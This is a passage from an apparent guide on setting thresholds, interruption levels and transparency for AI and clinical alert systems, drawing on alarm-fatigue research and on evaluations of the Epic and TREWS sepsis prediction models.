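The example rests on the assumption that people respond to alerts more often when more of them are true, which laboratory work mostly supports. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, had students work on a demanding task while alarms sounded that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the students responded to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The others tended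 to respond to all of the alarms or none.

If ward staff did the same, they would act on 14 percent of the looser system's alerts and catch about 22 events. With the stricter system, they would act on 38 percent and catch about 46. Both totals are roughly half of those in the example, but staff would still catch about twice as many events with the stricter system.

Matching is an odd strategy, because if the students could not tell one alarm from another, any reason to answer one was a reason to answer them all. A hospital that treats matching as a law of behaviour may also be too pessimistic, since students risk little by ignoring an alarm in an experiment, while a nurse who ignores one may lose a patient.

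Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Students tracked a moving target and monitored a system with an automated aid that was prone to one error or the other. False alarms hurt overall performance more. They made the students slower to act on alerts and less willing to rely on the aid's silence, while misses appeared to affect only reliance on silence. Lowering the alert threshold to be safe may therefore weaken both people's response to alerts and their reliance on silence.

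Wickens and Colcombe reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. Their student pilots kept a cursor on target with a joystick while a small traffic display warned of aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the aid missed 10 of 46 conflicts and raised 10 false alerts. In the second, with a lower alert threshold, it missed 4 and raised 16 false alerts. The pilots complied less with the second aid, but their accuracy and tracking improved. This is likely because pilots who could rely on the aid's silence had less need to check the traffic display. Wickens and Colcombe judged that systems prone to misses harm performance more than those prone to false alerts.

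The figures help to reconcile the two results. More than half of the aircraft in the cockpit experiment were real conflicts, so even the aid that was "prone" to false alerts had a PPV of 72 percent, compared with 78 percent for the other. The pilots never used a system in which six out of seven alerts were false. Their results support lowering the alert threshold when most alerts will still be true, which is seldom the case when the system has to detect something rare.

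Hospital records suggest that once a system's alerts are bad enough, people can stop responding more often to the accurate ones. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9 percent of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in one year. They overrode alerts for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list almost as often as alerts for a related drug (98.7 percent and 99 percent). Many of these overrides were probably justified, since in 70 percent of cases the patient had received the drug before. An engineer who tightens one rule in a system like this may see no change in response, because people judge each alert by the others they receive.

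### How process plants limit alarms

Refineries and chemical plants faced the problem of too many alarms before most hospitals did. In July 1994, operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. For guidance on alarms, the industry now uses EEMUA 191, a guide from the British-based Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation.

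Both define an alarm narrowly, as a signal that tells the operator about a condition needing a timely response. If the operator has nothing to do, the event may go in a log or on a display, but it should not be an alarm. A team of engineers and operators therefore reviews the alarms one at a time, in a process called rationalisation. For each alarm they write down the likely cause, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long there is to do it. They set the priority from the severity of the consequence and the time available, and remove any alarm for which they can't provide this information.

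The documents also give target rates, per operator:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal running | About 1 alarm per 10 minutes (roughly 150 a day) is very likely acceptable |
| Upper limit of what is manageable | About 2 per 10 minutes (roughly 300 a day) |
| Floods, meaning more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes | Less than 1 percent of the time |
| Mix of priorities | About 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high |

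These figures, including the 150, are rough guides because they come more from industry experience than from experiments. The median nurse filmed in the children's hospital study described earlier handled 75 alerts in at most six hours, so even a typical session slightly exceeded the process industry's upper limit.

A rate target can't replace the PPV calculation. If the 10,000 cases in the earlier example represent a month's work, the looser threshold produces 38 alerts a day and the stricter one about 10. Either would fit easily within a plant operator's allowance, even though 86 percent of the alerts at the looser threshold are false. The allowance assumes that every alarm has already been through rationalisation. It also covers everything that reaches the person, so a new AI system can add only as many alerts as the existing alarms leave room for. Approval requests from AI agents need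 a separate limit.

For AI alerts, the most useful part of the method is asking what the recipient should do. The answer has to be an action, such as "Examine the patient within 30 minutes and decide whether to take blood cultures", rather than a statement of risk, such as "This patient has a raised risk of deterioration". The hospital can then check whether a nurse on that ward has the time and authority to do it.

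Staff on a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center found that many audible alerts were for heart rates slightly outside the default limits, and that these alerts reset themselves before anyone came (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014, *Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units*). The team widened the limits and changed the remaining heart-rate alerts so that someone had to attend to them. The average number of audible alerts per week fell by 89 percent, from 87,823 to 9,967.

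The team reported no harm from missed cardiac events, but a short pilot may not include the rare patient whom the old limits would have saved. Emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped fell by half. That result is encouraging but weak, because such calls are rare on a single ward and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out chance or other changes. The programme showed that a hospital can remove most of its audible alerts without buying new equipment and without obvious harm.

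### Two sepsis systems, 2021 and 2022

Sepsis prediction is the best-documented case of an AI alert threshold in use, and two American systems produced very different early results. Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, built one of them into its software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold score of 6 or higher, the model alerted on 6,971 hospitalisations (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent).

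Those counts imply a sensitivity of 33 percent and a PPV of 12 percent, so staff would have to evaluate about eight alerted patients to find one with sepsis. (The journal first printed 15, and corrected the figure in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).) Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Only 183 of the patients the model identified had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerted hospitalisations.

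Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings and said a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses. This is right in principle, for the reason given above about response teams. But the model already missed two-thirds of cases at the lower threshold, so a higher one would have reduced false alerts only by missing even more cases. With an AUROC of 0.63, the model would not be a good detector at any threshold.

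Part of the dispute concerned what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company had in essence trained the model to predict sepsis at the moment clinicians recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health bodies use and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. A model that alerts after a doctor has ordered antibiotics can score well on accuracy without giving the doctor any new information.

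The other system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), came from Johns Hopkins University, and Bayesian Health now sells it. Adams and colleagues (2022) followed its use at five hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of about 18 percent. The company also cites the 18 percent figure, according to Healthcare Dive.

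The study compared alerts that clinicians confirmed quickly with alerts that they didn't, all in hospitals that had the system. It did not assign patients at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the case is clear or the ward is well staffed, and either would improve survival on its own. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but could not adjust for everything. The result is better evidence for the value of responding promptly than for the value of having the alerts.

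The two systems differ most in how often clinicians respond to their alerts. A companion study of TREWS by Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) found that it detected 82 percent of sepsis cases and that physicians or other senior clinicians evaluated 89 percent of its alerts, confirming 38 percent of those they evaluated. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Evaluating an alert and acknowledging one may be different actions, and the patients also differed, so multiplying these response rates by each model's sensitivity would give a false precision. But TREWS has a much higher sensitivity and a much higher response rate.

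The 89 percent is also hard to reconcile with probability matching. Clinicians confirmed only about a third of all TREWS alerts, but this low PPV apparently did not stop them from reviewing nearly all of them. The commentary credits the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design the system around their own work, but acknowledges that the training data, the definition of the target and the hospitals' support also differed.

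### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022 and counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still on the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The new model did better at every site and threshold. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the new model's PPV was 13 to 26 percent, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old one.

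| Site | Base rate | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% | 21 |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Its base rate near 2 percent and sensitivity of 60 percent are close to those in the worked example. The example assumed a specificity of 98 percent and got a PPV of 38 percent, while the real model had a specificity of 96 percent and a PPV of 20 percent, because losing two percentage points of specificity nearly halves the PPV when the event is this rare.

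The scores in the third column show the risk of copying another hospital's threshold. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 percent of its cases. The thresholds differed this much even though each site had already tuned the model on its own past patients.

Even the 60 percent figure overstates sensitivity. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30 percent of all sepsis cases, and counting them as misses lowers sensitivity there to about 42 percent. The definition of sepsis also required an order for cultures and antibiotics, so an untreated case doesn't count as a miss, and an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could help the patient meet the definition and so be counted as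 correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this last problem but think it is small, since sepsis rates did not change after the switch.

The last column of the table differs sharply from the PPV because it is calculated per score rather than per patient. The PPV in the table is the share of flagged patients who went on to develop sepsis at any time in the stay. In the last column, each score above the threshold is assessed separately, according to whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area, where the model was running without showing its output to staff. The PPV was 14.5 percent per hospitalisation, or 6 false alerts for each true one, and 4 percent per prediction, or 24 false alerts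 for each true one. A vendor can honestly quote the per-hospitalisation figure even though what nurses experience is closer to the per-prediction figure.

Hospitals often try to close that gap by muting the model for some hours after each alert. The two studies reached different results on whether this helps. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute and found that it greatly reduced alerts, but the PPV stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues applied a mute, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suspect that early false alerts, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, trigger a mute that blocks later correct alerts.

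That is a real risk, but the 0.53 may overstate it. In their analysis, an alert counted as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours. If a nurse responds to an alert ten hours before onset and watches the patient closely, the alert was useful and the mute did no harm, but both would count against the model. A safer mute would end early if the patient's score rose well above the level that triggered the first alert.

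Results for children are worse. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that Epic's paediatric model caught 36 percent of 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits in New York, and that 3 percent of its alerts were correct. The article adds that clinicians can be nearly certain a child without an alert doesn't have sepsis, because this was true 99 percent of the time. Staff reassured by the lack of an alert would be relying on the rarity of the disease, since about one in 900 visits involved sepsis and a model that never alerted would do as well on this measure.

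Northwell Health researchers pooled 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools and estimated the sepsis model's AUROC at 0.65. TechTarget reported Epic's reply that most of the evaluations tested first-generation models. The reply is fair given the four-site results, but the concern remains for hospitals that still run the first version.

Cleveland Clinic (2025) announced that Bayesian Health's platform, the commercial version of TREWS, had brought a ten-fold decrease in false alerts and a 46 percent increase in identified cases. Moving a threshold cannot do both, so the figures, if accurate, suggest a better detector. But they come from a press release, and the hospital group has invested in the company, according to Healthcare Brew's *Bayesian Health gets FDA clearance for sepsis monitor*. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the device on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket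 Notification*, 2026). This type of clearance means that the regulator found the device substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which doesn't establish whether it saves lives.

There is some evidence that sepsis alerts in general reduce deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis, found a 19 percent lower risk of death across 18 studies after emergency departments introduced an alert system. Hospitals may also improve their treatment of sepsis in other ways when they install one, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the alerts. As of 2026, the newer models are clearly better than the one that Michigan tested in 2021, but most of the Epic model's alerts are still false. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether the new version reduces deaths.

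A hospital choosing a threshold can use its own past scores to calculate the sensitivity, the PPV and the number of alerts per nurse per shift for each candidate, counting every alert that would have reached a person. Past scores don't show how likely staff are to respond. To measure that, the hospital could start with a strict threshold on a few wards and record how often a true alert led someone to examine the patient within the hour. It could then loosen the threshold in steps for as long as sensitivity times that share keeps rising. The steps have to be slow because, after 120 true alerts, a measured response rate of 70 percent could still be off by 8 points in either direction, and the stricter setting in the example takes 10,000 cases to produce that many.

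## Choosing how an alert reaches the person

The threshold determines which cases produce an alert, but not how the alert reaches people. The alert might be a line on a screen that people read when they like, or a block that stops their work until they phone a pharmacist. Forceful alerts are harder to overlook, but they do more harm when they are wrong, and most alerts about rare events are wrong.

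### Six levels of interruption

Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing and a doctor is about to prescribe a drug that the kidneys clear from the body. The hospital's software could display the latest kidney result beside the patient's name, place the patient near the top of a pharmacist's morning list, or show a line of text under the order as the doctor types. It could also open a pop-up, prompt the doctor for a reason for the full dose, or block the order until a pharmacist approves it.

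| Level | When it fits | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background display | People already watch the screen and can judge the situation themselves | Screen space | Nobody is looking when the value changes |
| Ranked list | There are more cases than anyone can check, and they can wait for the next review | Regular time set aside for review | Nobody opens the list, or the reviewer stops before reaching an important case |
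| Passive notice | The person is doing the related task and can correct it at once | A glance | People stop reading it |
| Interrupting message | The situation will get worse before anyone would next look | The interrupted task, and the time needed to resume it | People dismiss it by reflex or mute it |
| Demand for a reason | Legitimate exceptions exist, and someone will read the reasons | Time, and some irritation | People enter whatever clears the screen |
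| Hard stop | Exceptions are almost unknown, and a blocked action can safely wait | Delay for people who were right | It withholds something necessary, or people find a way around it |

The first three levels let people choose when to look. That is enough if they will look in time, as air traffic controllers watching a radar screen often do. An interrupting message takes that choice away. People cope with interruptions better between tasks than during one, so a less urgent message can wait until the doctor has signed the current order.

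### Ranking cases instead of alerting on them

Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, checks public health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the group first used threshold alerts for figures that strayed too far from their recent average, which produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. The group then combined alerts, usually by indicator, such as cases or deaths, but this hid important events.

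The reviewers gave up on the alerts and went through charts by hand, guided by intuition and the news. They typically found one or two events per session and missed others, especially in smaller regions. When they had used the alerts, they could not tell a calm day from a badly set threshold, since either could fill the screen with uninteresting cases.

The replacement ranks data points instead of applying a threshold. Users define what they expect the data to look like, and the software scores each data point by how far it departs from that expectation. Unlike raw counts, the scores can be compared between a county and a whole state, so the software can sort everything into one list. Reviewers start at the top, compare each chart with those of related regions, and record the type and severity of any event. They stop when the remaining cases no longer seem worth their time. The system covers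 up to five million data points a day.

Joshi and colleagues registered their measures in advance and evaluated the system for three months. In successive phases of three to four weeks, they added filters, overview maps and a history of each score. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session. They recorded events 54 times as fast as with manual inspection and five times as fast as with a bare version of the ranked list (six times in the paper's conclusion). These figures imply that ranking alone made reviewers about ten times as fast, and that the better interface accounted for the rest of the gain.

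The paper's abstract describes the 54-fold gain as a comparison with "traditional alert-based methods", but the reviewers had already abandoned the alerts for manual inspection. Only three reviewers took part, and they used the versions one after another, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Recording events faster also doesn't necessarily mean catching more outbreaks. Joshi and colleagues found that the broader patterns reviewers noted matched notable public health events, but they did not compare the individual records with an independent list.

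A ranked list always puts some case first, even on a day when nothing has happened, so it should show each case's score as well as its position. Reviewers also don't see cases further down the list. If they usually stop after 50 cases, someone should occasionally check a random sample of the rest to learn what they are missing.

### Notices that people can ignore

A large teaching hospital in Seoul uses passive notices for prescribing. If an order breaks a rule, a message appears beneath it as the doctor types, in red, orange or blue according to its seriousness. The message disappears if the doctor revises the order as recommended, but the doctor can also continue without responding to it.

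Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed 2.7 million of these alerts, which 993 doctors received between July 2016 and December 2017. The doctors overrode 61.9 percent of them, which Cha and colleagues consider low compared with the 49 to 94 percent in earlier reports. They suggest that the design may be responsible.

That is possible, but the study had no comparison group that received pop-ups. More than half of the alerts concerned doses, and a dose alert counted as heeded if the doctor then adjusted the dose. The message appears while the doctor is still typing, so some may have been about to make that change anyway. Cha and colleagues also did not judge whether the overrides were justified.

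A quiet design evidently does not prevent overrides from rising. The override rate began rising faster after about a year, and doctors' rates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. Staff turnover doesn't explain this, because the analysis included only doctors who prescribed in every month. Overload may be part of the cause, since doctors who received more alerts had larger increases and alerts became more frequent after the first year.

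### Grading alerts by likelihood

An alert that interrupts people can still show them how likely an event is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed and tested such alerts in 1988. Their experiment had only four participants, but researchers at Technische Universität Berlin later ran larger ones.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, asked 60 people to run a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an automated check flagged containers of the finished product that might be faulty. They earned money for correct orders and lost it for repairing a good container or leaving a faulty one unrepaired.

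Some participants had a single red alert that was correct 43 percent of the time. Others had a red alert that was correct 88 percent of the time and a yellow one that was correct 29 percent of the time. Both systems used the same detector and gave the same total number of alerts. Participants with the single alert responded to about 70 percent of alerts. Those with graded alerts responded to 99 percent of the red ones and 31 percent of the yellow ones, or 47 percent overall. They also made fewer wrong decisions about containers, completed more orders and reported more trust in the system.

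Half of the participants in each group could also inspect a container before deciding. With the single alert, they inspected 92 percent of the flagged containers. With graded alerts, they inspected 92 percent of the yellow cases but acted on 63 percent of the red ones without checking. Among these participants, both groups made similarly few mistakes, and the benefit of graded alerts was that they left more time for orders.

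In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then tested a version with three alert levels on 44 students, who could not inspect the containers. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The last two columns below are estimates that assume students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour.

| System | Alerts (PPV) | Alerts answered | Faults caught | Needless repairs |
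|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Two levels | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 18 | 10 |
| Three levels | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 20 | 9 |

In the experiment, grading significantly reduced needless repairs but not missed faults. Students with three levels answered one yellow alert in 34, so they treated yellow much like no alert. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that a single alert with a stricter threshold might have worked as well.

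A later experiment at the same university, *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this possibility. Participants missed the fewest events with a single, stricter alert, even though that detector missed more events than the others. An engineer should therefore try a stricter threshold before adding colours, and could send the doubtful cases to a ranked list.

The near-perfect response to red alerts may not carry over to rare events. If only 2 containers in 100 had been faulty instead of 30, the same red alert would have had a PPV of about 26 percent. People who match their responses to the PPV would then ignore most red alerts too.

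Grades can also describe something other than likelihood, such as severity. Red meant that a problem was serious in Seoul, but that it was probably real in Berlin. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from an extra alert level on their cockpit display, where the levels reflected the distance between aircraft. Staff who use one system that grades by severity and another that grades by likelihood will need different colours or words for each.

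### Habituation and changing warnings

Habituation, the weakening response to a repeated alert, also shows up in the brain. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) describes it as repetition suppression, a shrinking neural response to a repeated stimulus.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured habituation to security warnings with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply after people had seen a warning only twice, and fell further with more viewings. The researchers also designed a "polymorphic" warning, whose appearance changes. People habituated to it much less, both in the scanner and in a separate experiment that tracked their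 mouse movements.

A single session can't show whether attention recovers by the next day, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues ran an experiment over five days (*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, 2017). The changing warning kept its advantage throughout. Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018) quotes the researchers' finding that attention partly recovered from one day to the next, but not enough to offset the decline across the week. Four variations of the warning were enough to sustain attention.

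*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) supplements its measurements of brain activity with a three-week field experiment on how people responded to permission warnings on mobile devices. People heeded the standard warnings much less often over time. Adherence to changing warnings fell much more slowly and was still high after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business's *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that slight changes in appearance led users to heed warnings "20 percent more of the time", which could mean an increase of 20 percentage points or of one fifth.

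Three weeks is short compared with the years a nurse spends with the same monitor, so the benefit may fade. Varying an alert does not improve its PPV. If nine alerts in ten are false, a design that makes people look at all of them mainly wastes their time, and they may learn to ignore the new versions as well. Variation works best for a rare, accurate alert that people have started to click through. Designers should vary the border, layout or picture and leave unchanged anything that carries meaning, such as the colour for a lethal heart rhythm.

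People who habituate to one message may also respond less to others that look like it, which psychologists call generalisation. If a new AI system's pop-ups look like the old ones, staff could be partly habituated to them before seeing the first one. This is plausible but not established for workplace software, though giving the new alerts a distinct appearance takes little effort.

### Blocking a dangerous prescription

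In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that was almost a hard stop. It warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the university's hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered the combination, but some clinicians kept prescribing it.

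*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the team randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or the usual phone calls. The alert blocked the order and labeled the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection.

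After 57 percent of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, as the researchers wanted. The same was true of 13.5 percent of the 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered an alert. Strom and Schinnar write that the alert made clinicians 88 percent less likely to reorder, but that figure matches the fall in the odds of reordering. The share of cases in which they reordered fell by about half, from 86.5 to 43 percent. The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the alert, because a pharmacist's call could come later.

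The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end. According to Penn Medicine, the university's ethics board stopped the trial early, after six months, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days.

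The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alerts involved only 52 patients, and about one in 13 of them had a treatment delayed or withheld. The researchers did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, and they acknowledge that its benefits may not have outweighed its harms. Before the trial, the same ethics board had questioned whether leaving the control group without the alert was ethical.

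Counting every cancelled order as a success hides this kind of harm. A clinician who gives up on a necessary antibiotic is counted the same way as one who avoids a dangerous combination, because neither reorders within ten minutes. The researchers found the four patients by checking for delayed treatment each month, and any organisation that installs a hard stop should do the same.

Clinicians in the trial gave the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts, though it would have spared them a phone call, which suggests that few used it as a false excuse. Some may not have known about it, because the alert's main text mentioned only the pharmacy. An alert should state every legitimate way past it. Asking for a reason that someone can check against the patient's record is better than providing a free-text box, which people can fill with "will monitor".

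In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Strom says that hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example is prescribing isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A hard stop was less suitable for warfarin with the antibiotic because some patients urgently needed the drug it blocked.

### Assigning each output to a level

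The level should depend on how soon someone must act, whether a mistake can be undone, and how often the output is right. Engineers can assess these factors separately for each type of output.

1. Put any output that calls for no action in a background display or a log.
2. Estimate how long the person has to act, and compare this with when they would next look anyway. If the next look is soon enough, use a background display or a ranked list.
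3. If the person is already doing the related task, start with a passive notice beside it.
4. If the case can't wait and a notice would go unseen, check that the PPV justifies an interruption.
5. If ignoring the alert could cause permanent harm, consider demanding a reason. Use a hard stop only if exceptions are almost unknown, a wrongly blocked action can safely wait, and someone is always available to release it.

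For the fourth step, an interruption is worthwhile if:

PPV × probability of response × benefit of acting now > cost of one interruption

The benefit of an alert is the value of acting now rather than at the next routine look. If that is worth as much as avoiding 20 interruptions, the alert's positive predictive value (PPV) must exceed 5 percent when staff respond to every alert, and 25 percent when they respond to only one in five. A type of alert with a PPV below the required level belongs in a ranked list or needs a stricter threshold.

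| Output | Urgency | Can a mistake be undone? | PPV | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual case count in one county | Days | Usually | Low | Ranked list |
| Dose slightly above the usual range | Before the order is final | Usually | Low to moderate | Passive notice |
| Moderate sepsis score | Hours | Not if treatment comes too late | Low | Ranked list for a response team, reviewed several times a day |
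| Very high sepsis score | Minutes to hours | Not if treatment comes too late | Higher | Interrupting message |
| Warfarin with the interacting antibiotic | Before the first dose | Not always, whether the drug is given or withheld | High for the combination, lower for the need to cancel | Demand for a reason, followed by a pharmacist's check |
| Isotretinoin during pregnancy | Before the first dose | No, but the drug can wait | High if the pregnancy record is current | Hard stop |

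Another hospital might reasonably assign these alerts differently. For example, if a pregnancy record were outdated, the last alert would be false and the doctor couldn't dismiss it.

When in doubt, starting with the less forceful level is safer, moving up only if people miss true alerts. The organisation should review each assignment after three months and after a year, since the Pennsylvania alert weakened after three months and overrides in Seoul began to rise faster after twelve. If anyone would receive too many interruptions per shift, the organisation should start by moving the alerts with the lowest value on the left side of the formula down a level.

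## Deciding what the system shows about itself

After engineers choose how an alert reaches people, they need to choose what information comes with it. A room number and the word "monitor", as on the children's ward described earlier, is too little. But some kinds of added information make people more likely to accept incorrect output.

### Four kinds of transparency

The word "transparency" has two nearly opposite uses, according to van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Designers of remote-controlled robots may call a system transparent when the operator hardly notices it. Other researchers use the word for a system whose workings people can see. In this second sense, it covers at least four kinds of information:

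- what the system is doing now, such as which patient it is scoring and what it proposes (an AI agent's activity log belongs here)
- why it is doing that
- how sure it is
- where it tends to fail.

A system can provide one of these without the others. For example, a prescribing alert may list three reasons without showing that doctors rightly dismiss nine out of ten alerts like it. Engineers asked for "more transparency" should therefore ask which decision the staff can't make now, and what they would need to know to make it.

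### Three levels of information in one alert

Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used the US Army Research Laboratory's Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) bases the model on a psychological account in which people follow a changing situation by perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers its predictions, how uncertain they are and how likely success is.

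An imaginary sepsis alert might look like this:

| Part | What the nurse would see |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | "Bed 12: sepsis score high since 14:10. Examine the patient by 14:40 and decide whether to take blood cultures." |
| Level 2 | "Heart rate rose from 84 at 10:00 to 118 at 14:00. Temperature was 38.7°C at 13:50. No blood count today." |
| Level 3 | "About 25 in 100 patients with this score develop sepsis within 12 hours. The missing blood count makes this less certain." |
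| Known limits | "This score is often too high on the day after surgery." |

The last row is an addition to the 2014 model. Level 3 covers the uncertainty of a single prediction, while known limits come from testing the system on many patients. The system may show high confidence in the cases where it tends to fail. The law may require the provider to document more limits than this, but an alert has room only for those that apply to the patient.

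The nurse doesn't need every row at once. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the predicted outcome. The phone could show levels 1 and 3, along with any limit that applies, and let the nurse open the rest with one tap.

Chen and colleagues also warn against expecting transparency to raise trust. If a system is unreliable, showing people more about it should make them trust it less. A project that adds explanations to a poor detector to win back sceptical staff has the wrong goal.

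The review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes several tests of the model. In one, students chose between software-generated plans for unmanned vehicles. They were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all three levels, and they took no longer to decide. In a repeat of the experiment, participants again made the best decisions with the most information, but took longer. In a test with a simulated supply robot, adding the robot's uncertainty to the display brought no further benefit.

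Another experiment in the review shows that one unclear detail can cancel the benefit of a useful message. Participants guided a convoy while software recommended route changes. When the software added a reason, such as "Dense fog ahead", participants were less likely to accept recommendations uncritically and chose better routes. The benefit disappeared when the message became "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". Participants nevertheless reported more trust in the software with this version, or with no reason, than with the reason alone. The hour referred to when the software had received the report, but a reader could also think that the fog would last an hour or was an hour away. The sepsis alert therefore gives clock times and states what happened at each.

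Van de Merwe and colleagues found that transparency tended to help across their 17 experiments. It seemed to improve awareness and performance without adding mental workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. But results varied with the task and the display, and more than half of the studies had military settings, so they are weak evidence about hospital staff who have spent years dismissing alerts.

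### Giving people a way to check

People who can see the data behind an alert can check whether it is true. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this in four experiments with 256 students, using the simulated chemical plant from the Berlin research on graded alerts. In every condition, the detector caught 80 percent of faulty containers and raised false alerts on about 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so the positive predictive value (PPV) ranged from 10 percent for some participants to 90 percent for others.

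| Experiment | Participants | Conditions | Response when 10% of alerts were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No way to check an alert | Acted on about 16% of alerts by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | A check that took about 8 seconds | Checked most alerts and ignored few |
| 3 | 60 | A check that took about 14 seconds | Checked slightly fewer, with the same overall pattern |
| 4 | 60 | The 8-second check, plus another task to perform | Ignored most alerts |

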